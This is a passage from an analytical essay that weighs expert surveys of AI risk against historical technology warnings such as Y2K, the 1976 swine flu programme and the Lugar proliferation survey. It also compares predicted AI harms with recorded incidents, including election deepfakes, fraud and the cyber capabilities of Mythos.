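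The column then turned from extinction to how worrying the AI investment boom is, a question within economists' own field, where they have something to measure. It quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, which would put it within the 2% to 5% range where earlier technology booms peaked. If a panel is polled about overvalued shares while everyone is talking about extinction, its agreement or disagreement is still about shares, so the organiser's question can matter more than the week's headlines.

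The Clark Center Forum also describes how investors' main worry changed over the previous 18 to 24 months. They first feared that AI would not work well enough to repay its cost. Early in 2026 they feared it worked well enough to destroy software companies. By September they feared that shares were overvalued. A survey at any of these times might have found strong agreement, and another a few months later might have found equally strong agreement on something else. Some of those changes were reasonable, since AI had improved in the meantime. But a single survey can't show how long agreement will last.

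Organisers also choose when to hold a survey, and they often choose moments of alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) explains that recent events and incidents had made its authors' concern more pressing. Its panel consisted of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. According to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most of them expected AI with roughly human-level general ability within a few years, and a sizable minority feared that humans would lose control of the future. If institutions tend to commission surveys after incidents, the published results will show more alarm than surveys held on a fixed annual schedule would.

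In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These researchers agreed about what to do, but people who fear job losses, cyberattacks or extinction could all give that answer, so it is little evidence of which threat they believe in.

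Comparing this result with the 2024 survey, in which 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, also doesn't show whether opinion has become less favorable. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly.

### Asking the same people again

An organiser can measure how a news event affects a panel only by asking the same people the same question before and after it. LEAP comes closest to doing this. Its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

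Participants used a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and farming at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by that much. If a shared news event had driven most of the large changes, far more people should have moved up than down.

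Agreement grew more than the averages suggest. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The rise could come from nine months of better evidence, from experts reading the same news, or from small changes that moved people from one level to the next.

Comparing the two waves cannot show how the Mythos announcement affected forecasters' fears, because nine months of other AI news also came between them and the question was about AI's overall impact, not about any threat. The ninth wave's question about major harm events could show the effect of a future unexpected event, if LEAP repeats the question shortly before and after it. AIRO's weekly forecasts could also show a sudden jump, but only in forecasts made by AI models.

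Saeri and colleagues report that earlier tournament estimates of the probability of a disaster killing 10% of humanity by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, with experts in the 2022 tournament at the top of that range. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The estimate hardly changed during four years of rapid AI progress and heavy media coverage, but the 2026 experts were different people, and their forecast covered about half as much time. Nearly the same probability over a much shorter period means a higher risk per year, so concern may have risen.

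## Past warnings about technology, checked with hindsight

Nobody can check forecasts about AI in 2050 for a long time. But people have warned about new technologies for generations, and some of those warnings are old enough to judge.

### Health alarms from 1948 to 1971

In a 2004 book, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (Resources for the Future, 2004), a notice for a talk about the book, lists subjects including asbestos, the pesticide DDT, the flavouring MSG and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. By the time Mazur wrote, researchers had had another 30 to 50 years to find out which alarms were right.

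Of the 31 warnings in Mazur's book, 18 (58%) proved valid and 13 did not, according to Resources' review of it, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur took the cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies, so the 58% applies only to warnings that had become controversial. The share may be very different for the many warnings that never do.

Warnings that journalists or their sources had pushed hard were no more or less likely to be true than warnings that got routine coverage, so heavy coverage had a likelihood ratio of about 1 in Bayes' rule. With only 31 warnings, though, Mazur could have missed a real difference. If 15 had heavy coverage and 16 had routine coverage, the share of true warnings in the two groups could differ by up to about 35 percentage points through chance alone. All 31 had reached the news, so the comparison cannot show whether dangers that reporters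 write about are more likely to be real than dangers they ignore.

The source of a warning mattered more. Mazur found that warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 12 of 14 warnings from scientists were true, and 6 of 17 from everyone else. These numbers are invented, but they fit Mazur's totals. Scientists would then have issued 67% of the true warnings and 15% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3.

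One reason may be that scientists doing routine research would often have published a reassuring result too, while a campaign group would probably not have called a press conference to announce one. Another possible reason is that the later evidence came largely from scientists at the same kind of institution, who may have been readier to confirm a colleague's warning than an activist's.

Warnings were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. This fits the idea of an availability cascade, in which a run of scares makes the next one easier to believe.

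DDT fits neither rule well. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made the pesticide notorious, was a writer with some scientific training, not a researcher at an institution. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. Yet DDT did harm wildlife, and the case was arguably the most important in the rise of the modern environmental movement.

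### Alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had already called false alarms or over-regulation. Many came from Mazur's book and from critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner compared each case with the conclusions of scientific panels, or with published studies where no panel had reported.

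They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- The US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976.
- It required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977.
- Its food regulator was reluctant to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food.
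- In 1971 its agriculture department had farmers plant extra corn in case a leaf blight returned.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged some sensitive forests in the eastern United States. Another third were unsettled, such as whether long-term mobile phone use causes brain tumours. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false positives could rise from 4 to about 33.

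The definition also leaves out false warnings that regulators ignored. A small study in 1998 suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Large studies then found no link, and 10 of the 1998 study's authors withdrew their support for its findings. Hansen and Tickner do not count this case, because no government stopped the vaccinations. Their four cases are therefore all mistaken regulations, and the list contains more than four mistaken warnings.

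Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the criteria behind the original version of this study labelled highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the study treated cautious upper limits that regulators had assumed for safety as true values, and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would be another reason the study found so few false alarms. If Cox is right, some cases in the "real" third belong with the unsettled ones. They do not automatically become false alarms, because a risk that nobody has demonstrated may still exist.

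Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but the base rate, meaning the share of all warnings that are false, could be higher. Suppose that experts in one country issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are false, and experts in another issue 1,000, of which 500 are false. Critics of regulation in each country could still publish similar lists of their 88 favourite examples, because the lists depend on what the critics choose to write about. To find the base rate, a researcher would need a sample drawn from all warnings, including the ones that nobody disputed.

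### Warnings that people act on

A warning can look false because people listened to it. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause a disaster with probability $d$ if nobody acted, and precautions remove a share $e$ of that probability. If the danger is not real, there will certainly be no disaster. The likelihood ratio of a quiet outcome is then

$$\frac{P(\text{no disaster} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{no disaster} \mid \text{not real})} = 1 - d(1-e)$$

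When people have heeded a warning well and no disaster follows, that outcome is almost no evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose a real danger would cause a disaster 80% of the time if people ignored it, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If nobody takes precautions and nothing happens, the reader should lower that estimate to 17%, because a real danger would pass without disaster only 20% of the time. If precautions remove 95% of the probability of disaster, a real danger would pass without disaster 96% of the time, so the reader should lower the estimate only to 49%.

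The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is the best-known example. Programmers had written years with two digits to save storage space, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. People feared power cuts, lost bank records and grounded aircraft. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, and there were few serious failures when the date changed.

The UK government credited the Y2K repairs for the quiet New Year, concluding that "the hard work paid off". The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, agreed that the work had averted a crisis. But the New Year would have been just as quiet if the bug had been harmless.

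### Countries that prepared more and less

Places that did little about the Y2K bug are a better test, because a quiet outcome there is stronger evidence that the threat was exaggerated. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) used this comparison in *The Y2K scare* to argue that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries had done little or nothing. Few of them had any trouble in January 2000. Quiggin had predicted this in 1999, partly because many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year without serious failures.

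Italy was better prepared for the Y2K bug than it looked. In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, Umpleby (2017) reports that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and key businesses, and that apparently nobody told the government. When Italy's coordinator began checking with the utilities, they said they had already fixed the problem. In Russia and Ukraine, American and European organisations helped local engineers repair essential equipment.

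*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives rough figures for countries' spending in 1999 per telephone line, a stand-in for reliance on digital systems. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. If half the spending had bought half the protection, Italy's quiet January would have a likelihood ratio of $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ in the example above, much weaker evidence against the danger than a ratio of 0.2. Italy may have had more than half the protection, because countries that started late could use cheaper tools. The cost of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents.

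Quiggin rejects the claim that countries that started late were saved by work done elsewhere. If engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, repairs in America could not have protected Italy. If American repairs could protect other countries, Australia should have waited too. Umpleby's account partly meets this objection. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that worried people most, those running power networks, pipelines and chemical plants. Engineers who started late could learn from earlier repairs which equipment was vulnerable, and replace only that.

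Small businesses and schools are stronger evidence for Quiggin, since no multinational was repairing their computers. Quiggin takes their experience as proof that most organisations could safely have waited for something to break and then fixed it. A US government council on the bug replied that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Before the date change, over 70% of surveyed companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them.

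The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas, who ran international Y2K services at the consulting firm Deloitte, concedes that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat, and that systems depended on one another less than people had feared. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, and would have made an exception for critical systems that must run without interruption. So a panel would have been right to call the date bug a real fault in computers, but probably wrong to predict the collapse of society. The two sides still disagree about how much of the money was well spent. In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind in 25 years.

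Quiggin also explains why many experts might have recommended full repairs whatever they privately believed. A manager who advised waiting would gain little if nothing went wrong and take the blame if a system failed, while one who advised repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. The stock analysts who repeat the consensus face a similar choice.

Umpleby attended a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000. Some said they had not expected major disruptions, but nobody reported more disruptions than they had expected. If the managers' errors had been independent and as likely to be too low as too high, some managers should have expected too few disruptions.

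By November 1999, the US government had good reason to expect few Y2K disruptions worldwide, but the public did not hear about it. Reporters explained that "Good news is no news". They dropped some stories about possible disasters but did not tell readers that the disasters had become unlikely. A forecaster who relied on the news that autumn would have had the previous year's evidence of danger but little of the new evidence of safety.

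### Threats that people missed

Studies that start from a famous warning leave out the harms that nobody warned about, and often the warnings that nobody noticed. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's series on early warnings, published in 2001, contained only cases in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Its editors had invited industry representatives to send examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none that they thought suitable.

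Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed threats. Their evidence cannot support that comparison, because the agency searched for missed threats, while Hansen and Tickner applied a strict test to false alarms. Searching for false alarms and applying the strict test to missed threats might have led to the opposite conclusion.

Books about people who foresaw disasters can also mislead, because they leave out people who gave similar warnings and were wrong. In *Warnings*, Garber (2017) reviews a book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy about respected experts who warned of catastrophes. If only 1% of experts who disagree with their whole field turn out to be right, ten out of 1,000 will still be right, which is enough for a good book. Its readers would learn what those ten were like, but not that the other 990 had sounded much the same.

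Even so, missed threats show that experts can agree that something is safe and be wrong. People can also miss a particular harm from a threat that everyone is discussing. Public concern about the date bug had centred on power cuts and aircraft. From January 2000, the bug caused a computer system used in nine British hospitals, which had worked perfectly for the previous decade, to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received the wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. A health visitor in Yorkshire discovered the fault after noticing that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

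### Panels that left a record of their views

Mazur, like Hansen and Tickner, judged whether warnings were true but did not assess how many experts had shared them. Only a few old panels left a record of what their members thought.

#### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain of flu that resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One died. At a meeting in March, most members of the US government's vaccine advisory committee wanted to produce a vaccine and give it to the whole population as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Judging by the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea.

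Hansen and Tickner list the theories behind the decision. Major epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, dangerous strains seemed to return after sixty or seventy years, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Every committee member could have known all of this, so their agreement largely reflected shared information. The eleven-year theory was based on only three epidemics, in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

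In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 40 million people against swine flu. Some of them died as a result, and the epidemic never came. But the decision may have been reasonable at the time. The programme's budget was $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all the losses from a pandemic of that size, the programme would have been worth its budget as long as the probability of one was above about 3.5%, or about 7% if it could have prevented only half of them. This calculation leaves out the harm the vaccine did. A panel can be right that a threat deserves action even if the threat never materialises, so the absence of an epidemic is weak evidence about how good the panel's judgment was.

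#### Fifteen conservation issues

In 2009 a group of conservation specialists chose 15 little-known issues that might have large effects on wildlife and ecosystems. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed what had become of them. Five of the issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

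Eleven of the fifteen issues therefore had at least moderate effects, which looks like a good record. The panel was looking for poorly known issues, so it could not simply have copied the headlines of 2009. But the reviewers judged each issue partly by its coverage in news media and scientific literature, so an issue could score well by becoming fashionable. Synthetic meat has had publicity, for example, but that doesn't show how much it has affected wild animals. The scan may also have created some of the attention that later counted in its favour.

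The scanning project that picked the issues also reviewed them. It did not follow up a comparison list, so nobody can tell whether the panel chose better than chance.

#### The Lugar survey

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) most closely resembles the recent surveys of AI threats, because specialists gave probabilities with deadlines that have since passed. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in security and weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied. On average, they put the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world in the next ten years at 29.2%, with a median of 20% and answers ranging from 0% to 100%. For a terrorist attack affecting a major part of a city with a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material, both the average and the median were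 about 40%.

The survey also covered biological and chemical attacks by terrorists. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reported in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the attacks had happened.

This is weaker evidence against the panel than it seems. If the chance of a nuclear attack was 20%, a decade without one was still the likely outcome, at 80%. A sceptic who had put the chance at 1% would have given that outcome 99%, so ten years without a nuclear attack favour the sceptic by only 1.24 to 1. The four threats together are a better test. Lugar wrote that their combined risk over ten years was as high as 70%, though Booker and colleagues could not find how the answers produced that number. Compared with a sceptic who had put the combined risk at 5%, a decade without any of the four counts against the 70% by about 3 to 1. The question covered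 only ten years, but if the same risks had continued for another ten, twenty years without any of the four would count against it by about 10 to 1.

Prevention could explain some of the calm here too. Lugar had helped create a programme that, with Russia, had destroyed 6,624 nuclear warheads by 2005 and was securing weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. He held the survey to draw attention to such work.

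That aim may also have shaped the panel. Lugar and his staff chose the experts. When the survey asked about their governments' spending on preventing the spread of these weapons, 79% said it was too low and nobody said it was too high. Michael Krepon, who had taken part, tried to explain the forecasts' pessimism in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). He quoted Richard Betts, who thought that the people interested in the question were "those inclined to be worried about it". The journalist Carl Bialik had been harsher in 2005, arguing that arms experts tend to overstate risk because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Baxter, Booker and Scouras reproduce his argument in an appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024).

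The survey gave little support to any ranking of the threats. Booker and colleagues estimated from its charts that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Answers varied much more between experts than between threats. An unusually large number of answers fell between 50% and 59%, probably because many people wrote exactly 50%. Some of them may have meant that they had no idea.

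Lugar cautioned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who cited it ignored the caution. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that mentioned the survey and classed 105 as uncritical, including 15 that expressed doubts but used the figures anyway. Baxter and colleagues list a news post whose headline gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although that figure covered all four kinds of attack. A forecaster who saw these numbers in a newspaper, a thesis and a government report might have thought that three sources agreed, when all three took them from the same survey.

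The experts agreed most closely about the spread of nuclear weapons. For the next five years, 65 of 83 (78%) expected one or two new countries to acquire them. For the next ten, 60 of 77 (78%) expected between two and five. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, and no other country has openly acquired nuclear weapons since. The majority was right about the five years if North Korea counts as a new nuclear country. It was wrong about the ten years, for which only eight people had given a number below two. Of the 63 who answered for twenty years, almost three-quarters expected between four and ten new nuclear countries, and only three expected fewer than two.

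## Predicted and recorded harms from AI

Most forecasts of AI disaster have deadlines years away, so nobody can score them yet, as readers can now score the Lugar survey. But AI has already caused harm, and several organisations keep lists of the harms. Researchers can use those lists to check whether experts worry about the kinds of harm that have occurred and, in a few cases, whether a harm that many people predicted arrived.

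### Three lists compared

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks developers warn about, the risks researchers write about and the harms that have been recorded. The developers' warnings came from model cards, the short documents published alongside AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers' risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 frameworks. A later edition of the repository supplied the 24 risks in the Delphi study. The recorded harms came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures and misuse, which held 869 incidents in January 2025.

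| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The two categories missing from the table are biased or toxic output and technical failure. Together they made up about 81% of developers' warnings, 51% of incidents and, by subtraction, about 40% of researchers' risks.

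Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers share a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, because these harms depend on human behaviour that is hard to foresee. Their evidence is much stronger for developers than for researchers. People who write frameworks of AI risks tend to list each kind of risk once, whether they expect it every day or once a century. The 17% figure for malicious use is therefore a share of entries in published lists, not a forecast of how often it would occur.

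Part of the gap between 17% and 22% may also come from differences in sorting. People sorted the researchers' risks, while the AI model GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, its sorting matched the human sorting 83% of the time. It also put 32 risks that people had placed elsewhere, about 3% of the total, under malicious use. If it did the same with the incidents and made few mistakes in the other direction, more than half of the five-point gap would disappear.

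Developers' warnings show how copying can look like agreement. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, about 96% had a section that exactly duplicated another, and the 37,401 warnings in the comparison included only 2,863 different ones. A reader who saw thousands of cards warning of bias might think thousands of developers had each considered it, when most had pasted in somebody else's paragraph. Copying doesn't explain why the warnings rarely mention malicious use, though, because it was just as rare among the distinct warnings.

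### What a record built from news leaves out

The incident database gives every event the same weight. It counts a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers as one incident, and does the same for a Google image search for chief executives in which the first woman, after eleven rows of men, was a Barbie doll. Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the same ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions. In this small sample, their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

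The larger problem is that the database depends on journalists. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University, warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) that it therefore contains too many incidents that are attention-grabbing or tied to a current public debate. The attention a harm receives therefore affects both the forecasts and the data used to check them.

Suppose two AI threats each cause 1,000 harmful events a year, but reporters cover 5% of the events from one and 0.5% from the other. The database will hold 50 incidents of the first kind and 5 of the second. Forecasters who follow the news may also name the first threat ten times as often, so their predictions would match the record even though the two threats are equally harmful.

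A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. Researchers devoted 18% of their entries to socioeconomic and environmental harm, which made up 4% of incidents. They may have overrated it, or reporters may have had no single event to write about. Hoffmann lists possible harms that rarely happen as separate incidents, including AI's energy use, the effect on education of relying too much on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Her method also requires a direct link between what an AI system did and the harm, which diffuse harms seldom have. In the invented water example, the pump failure would enter the database within days because people were filmed queuing at tankers, but the maintenance records that slowly became inaccurate over ten years would probably never enter it.

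The database gained 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, out of more than 1,200 since 2020. That growth could come from more harm or from more reporters writing about AI.

### The threat to elections

The World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years (*These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing*, 2024). The Forum warned in January 2024 that AI was amplifying false information, which might "radically disrupt electoral processes" when almost three billion people were due to vote. According to a Munich Security Conference report (2024), a vice-president of the European Commission also likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", and most people polled in each of 16 countries said they were worried about it.

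*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares fears about AI in elections with what happened in 2024. Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos that people make with AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world that *WIRED* magazine had collected. They found deceptive intent in 39. Four of those were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, and the other 35 were attempts at political deception. The 39 cases without deceptive intent included parodies, chatbot errors and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who spoke to voters through a clone of his own voice.

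For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that supply never limited the spread of false material. People mostly accept and share false stories that fit what they already believe, so making such stories cheaper changes little.

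In October 2024, Munich Security Conference analysts compared election results with earlier polls and similarly found no clear sign that AI had swung any election. Both studies rely on publicly known cases, so they overlap and together provide weaker evidence than two independent studies would.

There are reasons to be careful with this result, one being that Kapoor and Narayanan were evaluating their own public prediction that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation. They acknowledge that the low total could mean the collection has gaps, although another list, from the German Marshall Fund, had only 133 entries. Both lists can contain only fakes that somebody detected, so they would miss a recording that fooled everyone who heard it.

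Warnings may also have helped prevent the harm, as repairs did with the date bug. The Munich analysts point to new laws and to a pledge by large technology companies to combat deceptive election content. They also note that the tools were still immature in 2024, so limited harm that year was weak evidence about later years.

Counting deepfakes also misses other harms from AI. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with news outlets. OpenAI detected and stopped the effort, but legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories. Politicians can also dismiss real recordings as deepfakes. The Munich analysts cite an Indian candidate who claimed that a recording of him criticising his own party was fake, although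 fact-checkers had found it genuine.

#### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 provided another test, with better AI and far more money. At the start of October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, reported that many of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI. Later that month the tracking project had found more than $137 million of spending on 220 advertisements, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought this was almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and attributed 90% of the advertisements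 to Republican-affiliated groups.

Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas. National Public Radio reported the result under the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026).

A party that buys most of the advertisements and loses might have lost by more without them, so its loss does not show that they had no effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar contests with and without the advertisements. Still, spending rose more than three-thousandfold and no obvious electoral disaster followed, which counts against the more dramatic predictions of 2024, at least for campaign advertising. It is weaker evidence about covert operations like the Iranian one.

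Voters also made little use of AI for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election. It also reports a test in which AI models correctly answered 92% to 95% of questions about how, when and where to vote. Election officials worried most about accuracy and AI content undermining public trust in the voting process. Election results would not necessarily reflect a loss of trust.

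#### A ranking that hardly moved

The quiet elections of 2024 did not change the World Economic Forum's ranking much. Computer Weekly's *Misinformation and disinformation are most pressing risks, says World Economic Forum* (2025) reported that misinformation was still the top two-year risk in January 2025. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published ten months before the midterms, ranked it second over two years, behind confrontation between states over trade and finance. Misinformation ranked fifth for 2026 alone and fourth over ten years.

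Respondents may have kept naming misinformation because it was still widely discussed, or they may equally have had more than elections in mind, since the 2026 report mentions social division and weaker responses to crises. Nobody can tell which, because the survey ranks a broad topic by severity without defining an event that would count as the harm. For the same reason, no record can show whether the respondents to the 2024 survey were right, even though the two years it covered are over.

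Respondents to the same survey ranked adverse outcomes of AI 29th among risks for the next two years in 2024 and 30th in 2026, although AI improved greatly in between. The Forum suggests that they see these outcomes as distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and misinformation.

### The same technology used for fraud

In 2020, experts at a workshop held by Caldwell and colleagues ranked the crimes that AI might make possible, and they ranked deepfakes high. Recorded incidents support that ranking better for financial crimes than for political ones. Of the incidents that Rao and colleagues sorted, 15% involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, while 7% involved disinformation, surveillance or large-scale influence. One of the frauds used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

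The difference makes sense, because a fake can swing an election only if it reaches many people and changes their votes, and most of them have already made up their minds. A scammer has to convince just one person for long enough to send money. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four scams in their collection as a separate problem, and remarked that better videos could make scams more convincing.

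A third use, making sexual deepfakes of women without their consent, fits neither account. The Munich analysts cite a 2019 estimate that such images made up about 90% of all deepfakes. Hoffmann found dozens of these cases in the incident database and writes that incidents involving pornographic content surged as apps for making it became easier to get.

Experts who named deepfakes as a threat in 2020 could have meant stolen elections, financial fraud or the humiliation of teenagers. A tally of their answers would show that they agreed on the tool, even if they feared different harms. The record so far supports the fears about fraud and humiliation much more than the fear about elections. Yet hardly any of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in 2024 named fraud as their greatest worry.

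The 15% figure does not measure how much money people lost. It also has the same news bias as the rest of the database, since a fraud that uses a famous face is more newsworthy than one that uses an ordinary email.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the threat that most panels share, but they are almost absent from the incidents that Rao and colleagues sorted. Fraud and disinformation account for nearly all of the 22% of incidents classed as malicious use. Weapons and cyberattacks, the category that the Delphi panel chose most often as a concern, make up at most about two percentage points.

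A gap this wide could mean that panels exaggerate the threat or that the record is incomplete. Companies that suffer an attack often prefer not to talk to reporters, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the attacker used AI. The record also stops in January 2025, before the models that now cause the most alarm existed.

#### What the Mythos evidence measures

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, which started an argument about how dangerous the model was. A month later, Insurance Journal reported in *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that some people in the cybersecurity industry thought the reaction was overblown. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats (Uren, *Open-Weight Model Advances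 Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026).

Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated finding weaknesses in software from exploiting known ones, and combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

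Epoch AI was less sure about finding weaknesses in software. Publicly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and produced four false positives.

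All of this is evidence of capability. The rising count of flaws does not by itself show rising harm, because these were mostly flaws that companies had found in their own software and could fix. Epoch AI says that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

The calm month after the April announcement was weak evidence against the threat. Anthropic had given Mythos only to organisations that were using it to secure software, so a quiet May was about equally likely whether or not the model would be dangerous in criminal hands.

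Hoffmann concluded in October 2025 that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model was, because simple, single-purpose systems had caused many of the incidents. A jump in capability may matter more for cyberattacks than for biased hiring software, but the incident record can't yet show this.

#### What the loss figures measure

Financial losses measure harm more directly. Forecasting Research reports that losses from cyber-enabled crime in the FBI's figures rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Part of the increase may come from more victims reporting their losses. The figures also do not separate crimes that used AI from those that did not, so they do not show how much of the increase comes from AI. They end in 2025 and contain nothing about Mythos.

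The LEAP forecasters predicted the same series. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. If it is rapid, the figures are $31 billion and $70 billion. The experts therefore estimate that rapid rather than slow progress would add 52% to the 2031 figure.

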